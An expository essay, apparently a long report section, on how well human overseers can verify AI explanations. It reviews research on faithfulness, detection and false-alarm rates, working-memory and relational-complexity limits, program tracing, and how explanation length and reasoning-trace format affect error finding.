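# How much complexity a human overseer can verify in an explanation

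## What does it mean to check an explanation?

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person, the overseer, decide whether to accept what a system produces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes among possible overseers both the developers who monitor a system's technical functions and the specialists who evaluate its outputs one by one. Often the overseer cannot judge an output directly and has to judge an explanation instead. An explanation is a set of statements offered as the reason why a system gave an output or why a claim holds. It may be a chain of reasoning, the case for a software change, a mathematical proof, or an account of what happens inside a neural network.

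People can check a three-line explanation but not a million-line one, and somewhere in between they stop finding errors reliably. Locating that range requires defining what counts as checking. Verification means checking an explanation well enough that the checker would probably have found an error if there were one. A sound proof that someone only skims before approving is therefore true but unverified. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a check must have a known chance of exposing an error and that the person performing it must be able to carry it out. These requirements conflict because checking the whole claim exposes more errors but may demand more attention or expertise than the person has. A narrow check is easier but exposes only the errors it covers.

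### Understanding, predicting and finding errors

Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and that one refusal comes with this explanation:

> The system refuses a loan whenever the applicant earns less than 30,000 a year, owes more than 40 per cent of that income, and has been in their current job for less than a year. This applicant earns 28,000, owes 14,000 and started work eight months ago. All three conditions hold, so the system refused. It would have approved the loan if any one of them had not held.

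An overseer who reads this will probably feel that she understands the refusal, but that feeling is weak evidence that she does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine common illusions. In one, people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. In another, people who receive an explanation, as overseers do all day, believe that whoever gave it understands the matter well and has explained it correctly and completely.

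Predicting the system is a harder standard, because other people can test it. Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict what the system will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the output, for example that an applicant with the same income and debts but two years in the job will get the loan. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to name a change to the input that would alter it, such as cutting the debts to 11,000. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines simulatability more strictly, requiring that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

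But people can predict well from a bad explanation. Suppose the system ignores how long applicants have held their jobs, but nearly everyone who comes to this bank with a low income and heavy debts is also new at work. The three-condition rule then predicts almost every decision, even though it is wrong about how the system decides. Shiffrin and colleagues give a historical example. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but then explained the answer in words with an argument that would have given wrong answers to slight variants of the problem.

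Successful prediction also doesn't prove that the predictor used the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for language models that stand in for human predictors, since a model can score well by solving the original task itself. An experienced loan officer could likewise guess most of the bank's refusals without reading the explanations.

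Finding an error is a different task, because the checker has to correctly identify the false statement or the gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, separate a reviewer's verdict on a proposed code change from the diagnosis behind it. A reviewer may rightly block a dangerous change but cite an unrelated fault, and fixing that fault leaves the danger in place. Similarly, an overseer who sends back the loan explanation because the 30,000 threshold looks arbitrary has not found the error if the mistake is in the debt figure.

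### Three checks an explanation can fail

The steps of an explanation may not support its conclusion. If the loan explanation said that the applicant owes 11,000, with everything else unchanged, it would read just as smoothly. But 11,000 is 39 per cent of 28,000, so the debt condition would not hold and the refusal would not follow from the rule. A patient reader with a calculator can catch this without access to the system. Research on explanations sometimes uses "verification" only for this kind of check. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses it for judging whether a recommendation is consistent with an explanation and a set of inputs, which takes the explanation itself as given.

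An explanation may lack faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the system really computes. With the 14,000 put back, the steps follow, but if the system ignores job length and refuses anyone with a low income and heavy debts, the explanation is a valid argument about some other system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

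Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the system well enough to do so would not have needed one. That seems right about reading an explanation, but an overseer can also test it. She can resubmit the application with five years in the job and everything else unchanged. If the system refuses the loan again, the explanation is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that such a test must be independent of the explanation. They discuss a method that describes a network's internal states in English, and they point out that a description can identify the right state but be wrong about what it does. For example, an engineer might use the description "the part that penalises new employees" to find the right lines of the loan program even if those lines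 have no effect on any decision.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg treat every explanation as an approximation, which by definition loses information. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, and for which inputs.

An explanation can also omit something important. Suppose the system applies the three conditions exactly as described, but also refuses everyone from one postal district, whatever their finances. This applicant lives elsewhere. Every statement in her explanation is true, the steps follow, and changing how long she has held her job produces the approval that the explanation predicts. An overseer who only has to decide whether this one refusal was in order can accept the explanation, but one who has to approve the system for general use would miss the postal rule and the possible discrimination. Lage and colleagues mention two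 older terms for this distinction, soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth").

Omissions are hard to find because the explanation contains no false sentence to point to. Chen and colleagues treat the equivalent in code, a missing safeguard, as a separate class of defect. The overseer has to think of the question herself (does the address play any part?). No usable explanation includes everything, so what counts as an omission depends on the decision she has to make.

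### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Measuring a checker takes two numbers. The detection rate, D, is the share of errors present that the checker finds. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly marks as flawed. Both ideas are familiar from the psychology of perception. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* sets out four possible outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. (The last term is confusing in this setting. It means rightly reporting that no signal is there, so for an overseer it corresponds to accepting a sound explanation.)

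Take 100 explanations, ten of which contain one error each, and give them to four imaginary checkers. The coin-tosser's figures are averages.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed among accepted | Flawed among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | none accepted | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 10% | none rejected |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
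| Reads with care | 70% | 10% | 3.6% | 44% |

A checker who rejects every explanation has the highest possible detection rate, but the overseer learns nothing about which explanations are flawed. One in ten of the rejected explanations is flawed, the same rate as in the original set, and the overseer has also thrown away 90 sound ones. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with automatic checks on the work of AI agents, calls a gate of this kind "worthless" and requires both error rates. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls checking programs that behave this way "all-reject" and uses a scoring rule that gives them no credit. The careful reader misses three errors, but the share of flawed explanations among those accepted is just over a third of the original rate.

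The table's figures come from Bayes' rule. The odds that a rejected explanation is flawed equal the odds before the check multiplied by D/F. For the careful reader, the odds are 1 to 9 multiplied by 7, or 7 to 9, which gives the 44 per cent. For an accepted explanation, the multiplier is (1 − D)/(1 − F), here one third. When D and F are equal, both multipliers are one and the check provides no information, however high D is.

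A checker can also raise her detection rate by growing more suspicious, without getting any better at spotting flaws. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains how the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together separate sensitivity, the ability to tell one kind of case from the other, from bias, a readiness to give one answer. The detection rate also depends on what a study counts as a detection. A checker who rejects every item without examining it scores 100 per cent if any rejection of a flawed item counts, but zero if she has to name the error.

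### Kinds of complexity

Error rates depend on what the checker has to read, and "complexity" covers at least five properties of an explanation that hinder checking in different ways.

The simplest measure of an explanation's complexity is its length, in statements, lines or pages. A list of 300 refusal rules that each test a single figure is tedious to check, but a reader can go through it one rule at a time and lose little by stopping halfway.

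An explanation can get shorter even as it introduces more new concepts. The bank might define a "strained applicant" as someone with debts above 40 per cent of income and less than a year in the job, and then refuse strained applicants who earn under 30,000. For a reader who has learned the definition, "strained" is a chunk: several items that a person has learned to treat as one. Chunks save room in working memory, the small, short-lived store in which people hold items while they reason, but they also hide the items they combine. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with speed. Someone who reads speed off a dial handles one quantity instead of two, distance and time, but cannot tell from the dial how speed depends on either. Similarly, a reader who thinks in terms of strained applicants has stopped looking at the 40 per cent threshold and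 may miss a mistake in it.

Interaction order is the number of variables a person must consider together because the effect of each depends on the others. Andrews and colleagues explain it through relations with slots to fill. "Fido is a dog" has one slot, "an elephant is larger than a mouse" has two, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 has three, and the proportion 2 : 3 = 6 : 9 has four. In the loan case, the order depends on what the overseer wants to know. To confirm that the three conditions hold, she can check them one at a time. To work out what a rise in income would do, she must consider income, debts and job length together, because income enters two of the conditions and those two matter only if the job is recent. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, argue on similar grounds that complexity is better measured by how much a person must process in parallel to do the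 task than by the number of variables or relationships in the system.

Explanations also vary in how deeply their steps depend on one another. If the bank works out yearly income from payslips, the debt ratio from yearly income, and a risk grade from the ratio, a mistake with the payslips can make every later result wrong, even though no step is hard by itself. Depth and length can differ greatly. Lipton notes that in decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions, the whole tree may grow much faster than the path that any one case takes through it. A full tree of yes-or-no questions ten levels deep holds 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten.

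An explanation is harder to check when the reader has to compare parts that are far apart. For example, page 2 of the bank's documentation might define income as income after tax, while the calculation on page 40 uses income before tax. Either page could be correct alone, so a reader can find the error only by comparing them. Such an error is "delocalised", the word Dunsmore, Roper and Wood use in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* for software defects where the information needed to recognise the fault is scattered through the program. Comparing every page with every other would take 780 comparisons in a 40-page document and 3,160 in an 80-page one.

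No single number can measure all these kinds of complexity, partly because they do not add up in the same way. Every step adds to an explanation's length, but Andrews and colleagues equate the complexity of a task with that of its most complex step, so a hundred easy steps never amount to one step with four interacting variables. One kind of complexity can also be traded for another. Splitting a four-variable step into simpler ones lowers the interaction order but makes the explanation longer and often deeper. A combined score might stay the same after such a rewrite, even if the errors a reader is likely to miss changed completely. Doshi-Velez and Kim accordingly treat the form of the chunks, their number, how they combine into larger structures and how they interact as separate dimensions.

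How hard an explanation is to check also depends on the reader. Beckmann and Goode use "complexity" for the task and its circumstances and "difficulty" for what a particular person experiences. A loan officer finds the same rule easier than a newcomer does because she already has the chunks.

### Why a person still has to judge

Two lines of AI research depend heavily on people's ability to check explanations. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. The term originally referred to the problem of how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, according to the 2016 definition cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues,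 2022) shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

The proposed methods reduce the human's task but don't eliminate it. In debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling uses layers of AI evaluators to help supervise other AI systems, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes those layers as ultimately grounded in human judgement.

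Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI system arrives at its outputs, often by examining its internal states. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", so by definition a person has to be able to understand the explanation. Testing an explanation on the system also requires human judgment. For example, researchers who think that some internal state of a language model represents Texas can replace it with one that represents California, ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. A person still has to work out that the explanation predicts "Sacramento" and decide how much one such result supports the rest of the explanation.

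An organisation could hand this last judgement to another AI system, but someone would then have to decide whether to rely on that system and on what grounds, which is again a decision about an explanation. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about laboratories where AI already produces at least three quarters of new code, warn that the volume of work may overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That may go too far, since a signature at least settles who is responsible. But if someone would have approved the work whether or not it was sound, their approval is no evidence that it is sound.

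## How much can a person hold in mind and work through at once?

Anyone checking an explanation has to keep some parts of it in mind while working on others. Psychologists have measured how much people can store for a few seconds and how much they can work on in a single step. The limit on a single step matters more for overseers, because taking notes helps less with it.

### Seven items or four chunks

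The best-known figure for short-term storage is seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, drew it from two kinds of experiment. People who hear a string of digits can repeat back about seven. People can also distinguish roughly seven levels of a single quality. Listeners identifying tones by number never confused two or three pitches, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Across the qualities Miller reviewed, including loudness and the saltiness of water, the average was 6.5 levels. Miller withheld judgment on whether all these sevens had a common cause, but he suspected a coincidence.

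Only the memory result bears directly on checking explanations, and later work lowered that number. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that people can hold about four chunks, with averages between three and five. He defines a chunk as a group of items that have strong associations with one another and much weaker ones with the other chunks in use. His example is the twelve-letter string "fbicbsibmirs". A reader who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

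The estimates of seven and four items are compatible if people group items in ordinary memory tests. Someone who hears seven digits may store them as two or three short runs, and can keep repeating them silently. Cowan relies on experiments that make this difficult, such as having people say one word over and over while the items appear. Psychologists still disagree about the number. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared Cowan's four units with a rival theory's seven, and found that on one task, giving people longer to look at the material did not change the estimate.

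Unlike someone repeating a list, an overseer has to store earlier results while working out new ones. Cowan leaves such tasks out of his evidence because the two jobs compete for the same space. In one of them, the n-back task, people compare each item in a running series with the item n places earlier, which is difficult even when n is three. Four chunks may therefore overestimate what someone can hold in mind while following an argument with nothing written down.

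When people exceed the limit, they often mix things up instead of forgetting them. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged. A checker may not notice this kind of error, because nothing feels missing. For example, a reader who swaps a bank's income limits for single applicants and couples still remembers two correct figures.

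### Variables that have to be considered together

Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that psychologists should define the limits of reasoning by how many related variables a person can process at once, not by how many items they can store. They give the example of adding 79 and 86 in one's head. Working out 9 + 6 is processing, because both numbers constrain the answer at the same time, whereas keeping the partial result for later is storage.

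Halford, Wilson and Phillips measure complexity by the number of variables a person has to relate in one step. This measure, relational complexity, is close to interaction order. They put the limit for adults at about four related variables, and they call it a soft limit. How much money people have, for example, affects which restaurant they choose. The importance of the occasion also affects the choice, but perhaps more when they have plenty of money than when they have little. Hunger might make them extravagant, but only if they are not really poor.

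A problem can be short and still run into this limit. They borrow a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? There is hardly anything to store, and everyone is an expert on the days of the week. But the solver has to relate several of the phrases to one another before she can even find a first step. (The answer is Wednesday.)

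*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested the limit with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this type of data. Each problem paired a bar graph with an incomplete description, and participants chose the wording that made the description true. One topic was people's taste in cakes. The ratings below are invented but show a three-way interaction of the same form.

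| Cake | Rating if fresh | Rating if frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, iced | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Carrot, iced | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Chocolate, plain | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Carrot, plain | 7 | 4 | 3 |

People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. How much stronger depends on whether the cakes are iced, which makes this a three-way interaction. The preference for fresh is three points stronger for carrot than for chocolate when the cakes are iced, but only one point stronger when they are plain.

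No single part of the table shows that last fact. The iced cakes alone show the preference growing by three points, but not whether icing affects that growth. Averaging the iced and plain cakes shows the preference growing from 1.5 for chocolate to 3.5 for carrot, but removes any information about icing. The researchers chose interactions because participants couldn't solve them in separate pieces. If they could have, the experiment would have measured their patience more than their capacity. The researchers also tried to keep the amount of reading equal by comparing two three-way problems with one four-way problem that had the same number of bars.

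A fourth variable makes even the description hard to follow. Suppose icing increases how much carrot cake strengthens the preference for fresh cake, and does so more for adults than for children. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones. *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release on the study, quotes one comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." On five-way problems, participants did no better than chance.

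The experiment tested thirty people on one kind of graph, which is a narrow basis for a general law of thought. The phrase "four variables" is also ambiguous, because Halford, Wilson and Phillips count the outcome as a variable. By their count, three factors and the choice of restaurant make four variables, and a four-way interaction relates five (freshness, flavour, icing, age and the rating). It seems safer not to give a single capacity figure, and to say only that trained people began to fail between three and four interacting conditions and were guessing at five.

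Halford also warned, in the University of Queensland release, that an overloaded worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and so make the wrong decision. For an overseer this is worse than getting stuck, because an overseer who is stuck can ask for help. One who has unwittingly averaged over a variable will have a partly right answer and may not realize she needs help.

### Running a process in the head

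Many explanations describe a process, and one way to check them is to imagine the process running. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, studied a very simple case in nine experiments with 313 people in total. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans in advance. Participants watched an animated ball bounce and vanish, then had to imagine the rest of its motion up to a set point.

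People's estimates agreed with the true path when they tracked one ball, but were much worse with two. Balaban and Ullman compared the responses with two computer models, one that moves both balls in tandem and one that moves a single ball at a time. The one-at-a-time model fitted better. Further experiments ruled out several other explanations, including the difficulty of making two responses, complicated physics and a lack of motivation. Ullman told the Harvard Gazette, in *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*, that offering people "a bunch of money" for correct answers did not seem to matter.

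People did slightly better when the two balls moved together, presumably because they could treat the pair as one object. They did far better when the balls stayed visible until the end. This fits the finding reported in *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* that people can typically follow about four moving objects on a screen. The bottleneck is therefore imagining the motion, not attending to two things. It is an open question whether the limit of one also holds for what people more often have to imagine when following an explanation, such as two parts of a program running at the same time.

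Programs are closer to what overseers check. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, ran four experiments on tracing, which means working out in one's head what a program will produce from given inputs. For each experiment, they recruited 15 people online with basic competence in Python programming and told them not to write anything down.

The first experiment measured only storage. Participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to supply the value for every name. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five of the 15 participants averaged nine or better with both kinds of name, so a list of ten was probably too short to find their limit.

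In the second experiment, people also had to calculate. They saw a program one line at a time and could not look back. Most lines defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. Each run stopped at the first wrong answer, on average around the eighth of eleven lines. Crichton and colleagues convert this to a capacity of about six pairs. The drop from the first experiment was not statistically significant, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

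Of 101 errors, 53 fitted a swap, in which someone uses one variable's value in place of another's. For example, if m is 5, r is 8 and the next line asks for r + 1, someone who answers 6 has probably used the value of m. The median swap came at line 7, whereas the median for other miscalculations was line 3.5. This agrees with what Oberauer found for word lists. These figures may exaggerate the effect, though, because with more variables in play a random wrong number is more likely to match some possible swap.

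In the third experiment, the researchers put the whole program on screen but blurred each line until the participant moved the mouse over it, so they could see what people read and when they went back. In 45 per cent of trials, people read linearly, from the first line down, and memorised values as they went. In the other 55 per cent, they worked on demand, starting at the last line, which asked for the answer, and looking up each value when they needed it. Nine of the 12 people whose results counted used the same strategy in at least 70 per cent of their trials.

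On-demand readers returned to each line 1.37 more times on average than linear readers, and they returned most to the lines that combined other values. Typically they had looked up one number and lost their place, although returning to a line doesn't always mean the reader forgot something. The distance between a variable's definition and its use made no significant difference. But these programs were only about seven lines long, so the result gives little reassurance about delocalised defects in real code.

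The fourth experiment split the calculation into functions, which are named blocks of code that call one another. Participants could see one function at a time by clicking on its name, and the order of the names gave no clue to the order of the calculation. Crichton and colleagues expected most people to start with the main function and follow its calls, but in 54 per cent of trials people started somewhere else. Many seemed to click through the functions, remember what they could and assemble an answer at the end. Neither strategy now led to significantly more return visits than the other. Reading straight through seems to help when each step comes after the steps it relies on, but to lose its advantage when readers have to work out the order themselves.

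### Why people overestimate what they can follow

Participants in these experiments soon discovered their limits because they had to produce answers. According to the University of Queensland, their confidence fell along with their performance as the interactions became more complex. People who read an explanation without having to produce answers often think they have understood more than they have, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

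Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, and the second ratings were lower. Ratings fell less, or not at all, for facts, procedures and the plots of films, which suggests that people were not simply becoming more modest when asked twice.

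The basic effect has held up in later work. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications, with about a thousand participants, of a study that had extended the idea to political policies. People again reported less understanding after trying to explain how a policy works. The original study also found that participants' political views became more moderate, but this did not replicate.

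Rozenblit and Keil suggest that the illusion arises partly because people mistake what they can see for what they have in their heads. This applies directly to overseers, since someone looking at a lock, or at a page that explains one, can answer many questions by looking again. Imagination can mislead in a similar way. Ullman told the Harvard Gazette that he can close his eyes and see a tower of blocks fall, and that "It doesn't feel limited." An overseer could check whether she has followed an explanation by putting it away and writing out the steps. This would expose gaps in her understanding, but not necessarily errors in the explanation.

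### What expertise and paper change

A fair objection to these experiments is that real reviewers know their subject and take notes. Most of the experiments used random letters, arbitrary numbers and invented data, so participants could not draw on what they knew, and Crichton and colleagues also banned pen and paper.

Expertise raises the storage limit. Miller emphasised that people stretch it by recoding what they see into larger chunks, and there seems to be no fixed ceiling on how much one chunk can hold. Expertise can also change what people perceive. Most listeners can reliably identify five or six pitches, but Miller mentions that a trained musician with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60. Crichton and colleagues expect that people would trace a program differently if they recognised its structure, such as a standard sorting method, but they deliberately used test programs with no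 recognisable structure.

But chunks help only once a person has formed them. Cowan excludes studies with nonsense words because people may have to store an unfamiliar word as several separate sounds. A term that an AI system coins for its explanation may burden the reader in the same way at first. General expertise is not enough either. The participants in the 2005 experiment were used to reading interactions but still did no better than chance on the five-way problems, presumably because they had no chunks for those particular combinations. Even an expert may miss a mistake inside a chunk, because a chunk hides the relations it contains, as the earlier speed dial example showed.

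Paper and screens help with storage more directly. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments would have come out very differently if people had been able to write down values. Programmers need this help because some functions in Python's standard library have up to 18 variables in use at once, more than twice as many as the average participant could recall. Some programming tools list every variable available at the current line or show everywhere that a variable occurs. But when Crichton and colleagues were writing, GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, had no place for rough notes on the screen where reviewers read proposed changes.

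Notes can also turn a problem with many interacting variables into a series of small ones. With the cake ratings written down, seven subtractions yield the three-way interaction. Four give the preference for fresh in each row, two give how much that preference grows from chocolate to carrot, and one compares that growth between the iced and plain cakes. A four-way interaction takes 15 subtractions and a five-way interaction 31. Each subtraction involves only two numbers, so a patient person taking notes could solve a problem on which the academics could only guess.

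She would have replaced a hard step with a long procedure, which she would still have to choose. Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that people solving the days-of-the-week puzzle feel the most load while planning how to split it up. A pencil helps little until the solver has realized that the day before yesterday plus five days is the same as today plus three. She may also finish all 31 subtractions correctly without being able to say what the last number means. She could then confirm that the figure in an explanation was calculated correctly, but not that it was the right figure to calculate.

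Notes also contain only what the reader thought to write down. Two lines on paper would make the conflict between the bank's two meanings of income obvious, but a reader who does not yet suspect a conflict has no reason to copy them out.

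## How does checking change as an explanation grows?

People can work with only a few things at once, so we would expect them to check long explanations less well than short ones. Several experiments have tested this by varying the explanation. They give good evidence that people spend longer on bigger explanations, and some evidence that people feel surer after reading them. They show much less clearly how many more errors people miss, partly because nearly all the explanations were short.

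### Rules with more lines and more concepts

Lage and colleagues showed people rules about aliens' tastes that a computer had supposedly worked out. Under one rule, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding on a sunny day, wants either spices or a mixture of vegetables and grains. Participants had to choose a meal that fitted the rules, judge whether a suggested meal fitted, or work out whether a change in circumstances would alter that judgement. A parallel version used medicines instead of food. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from experience, as a loan officer might if the rules were about loans.

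The sets of rules had two, five or ten lines. In a separate experiment, they contained one, three or five new concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions. Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, while each extra line added about one second. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because participants had to work through every concept but could skip any line that didn't apply.

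People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and its own line of definition than when the rules spelled out the combination in full each time. Lage and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. Participants also probably never used a concept often enough for it to become a chunk, since every question was about a different alien.

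Neither the number of lines nor the number of concepts had a significant effect on accuracy, but this may not hold in general because the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a loss of accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they believe this is why the difficulty showed up in the response times instead.

Lage and colleagues excluded most of the people they recruited. They analysed 367 of 900 participants overall, and 128 of 300 in the experiment on size. To be included, participants had to answer all three questions correctly in at least one of two practice rounds, so the results cover only people who had already shown they could do the task. The aim was to remove people who were rushing through for the money, and Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the accuracy figures. It would also have removed people who were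 trying hard but found the rules confusing, whose accuracy one would expect to fall first.

Ten lines is also a short explanation. It fitted on one screen, and participants could look for the line that applied and ignore the rest. They never had to compare distant parts or ask whether the rules were correct. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train algorithms to stand in for human test subjects. They point out that the explanations in studies of this kind contain everything needed for a perfect score. Such studies measure whether people can read an explanation without making mistakes, which is only part of verification.

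Accuracy may fall somewhat even within this narrow range. When each line listed five possible foods or medicines instead of two, the odds of a correct answer were about 30 per cent lower in both versions, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The food results are also compatible with the odds falling by about a third between two lines and ten, and equally with the odds rising.

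The type of question mattered far more. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were at most a quarter of the odds of choosing a meal correctly. An overseer may do well at confirming that a rule covers a case but fail to work out, from the same explanation, what happens when the case changes.

### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice when a model makes a bad mistake. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some people's model used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others' used all eight. Only half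 of each group saw the model's formula.

People who saw the two-part formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw the eight-part formula were the worst, behind even those who had seen no formula at all. (The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance, but it came out the same way in the first two experiments.)

The mistake came at the end, with a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who had a model tended to guess too high compared with a group that had none, but those who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result. The number of facts in the model did not seem to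 have much effect on whether people corrected it.

The explanation was completely faithful, since the formula showed the numbers the model used and the steps that led to the predicted price. The error was in the model, which ignored the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, so a person could find it only by considering something the formula left out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail drew people's attention away from the apartment itself. Two further experiments support this. When participants had to estimate all the prices before they saw the model, those who saw the formula did no worse than the others. The disadvantage also largely disappeared when a message warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

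Overseers could easily adopt the early estimate. The warning is harder to adopt because someone must already know which cases are odd. The experiments also measured how far people moved away from a price, so they don't show how often people noticed a bad prediction. Someone who thought the prediction was absurd but lowered it only a little would look much like someone who had noticed nothing.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects how well people can tell which model is more accurate. People seem to predict a small model more easily without getting better at catching its mistakes. Shortening an explanation until people can simulate the system may therefore improve verification less than the simulation scores suggest.

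### Finding one error in four steps

Language models explain themselves in prose, often as a reasoning trace, the series of steps a model writes before its answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured how well people find errors in short traces. They recruited 50 people through class announcements at their university. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the traces, which averaged 3.8 steps and answered questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The researchers planted a single error in some traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants which step, if any, contained an error.

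Each problem came in six formats.

| Format | What the reader sees | Planted errors correctly located | False-alarm rate | Share preferring it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The answer, with no extended reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Chain of thought | One step after another | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Self-consistency | The majority chain out of several, with a score for agreement | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
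| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the plan carried out | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

With a plain chain of thought, people located nearly every error and rarely saw one that wasn't there. By the Bayes' rule calculation used earlier, a flag on one of these traces multiplies the odds of a real flaw by at least 12. A flag on a Plan-and-Solve trace multiplies them by about three. (These are minimum figures, because a person who flagged a flawed trace but chose the wrong step gets no credit.)

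Participants preferred the more structured formats, as Lim and colleagues emphasise, but the gap was small, with 13 people choosing Plan-and-Solve and 11 choosing chain of thought. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people picked chain of thought than any other. Least-to-Most was the most common choice for locating errors, and participants did locate over 90 per cent of them with it, but they also flagged a fifth of the sound traces. People can apparently tell that a format helps them find errors without realising that it also leads them to see errors that aren't there.

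The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each participant judged each format once in this task, so each row is based on at most 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed traces. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates differ by only a handful of answers. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, and by the sixth they presumably had a good idea of the solution. The random order spread this advantage across the formats, but seeing the problem repeatedly probably raised the scores overall. The formats also differed in length and wording, so the results don't show which feature makes a format hard to check.

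Still, people failed to locate more than 40 per cent of the errors in some four-step traces. Reading four steps should not take much patience, and participants could look back as often as they liked, so length alone can't have made those errors hard to find.

Participants also disagreed about which step contributed most to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format. The formats with explicit plans made it somewhat easier to see where the reasoning changed direction, but not which steps mattered. This would be a problem for an overseer who hoped to save time by reading only the important steps.

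### Errors that leave nothing to point to

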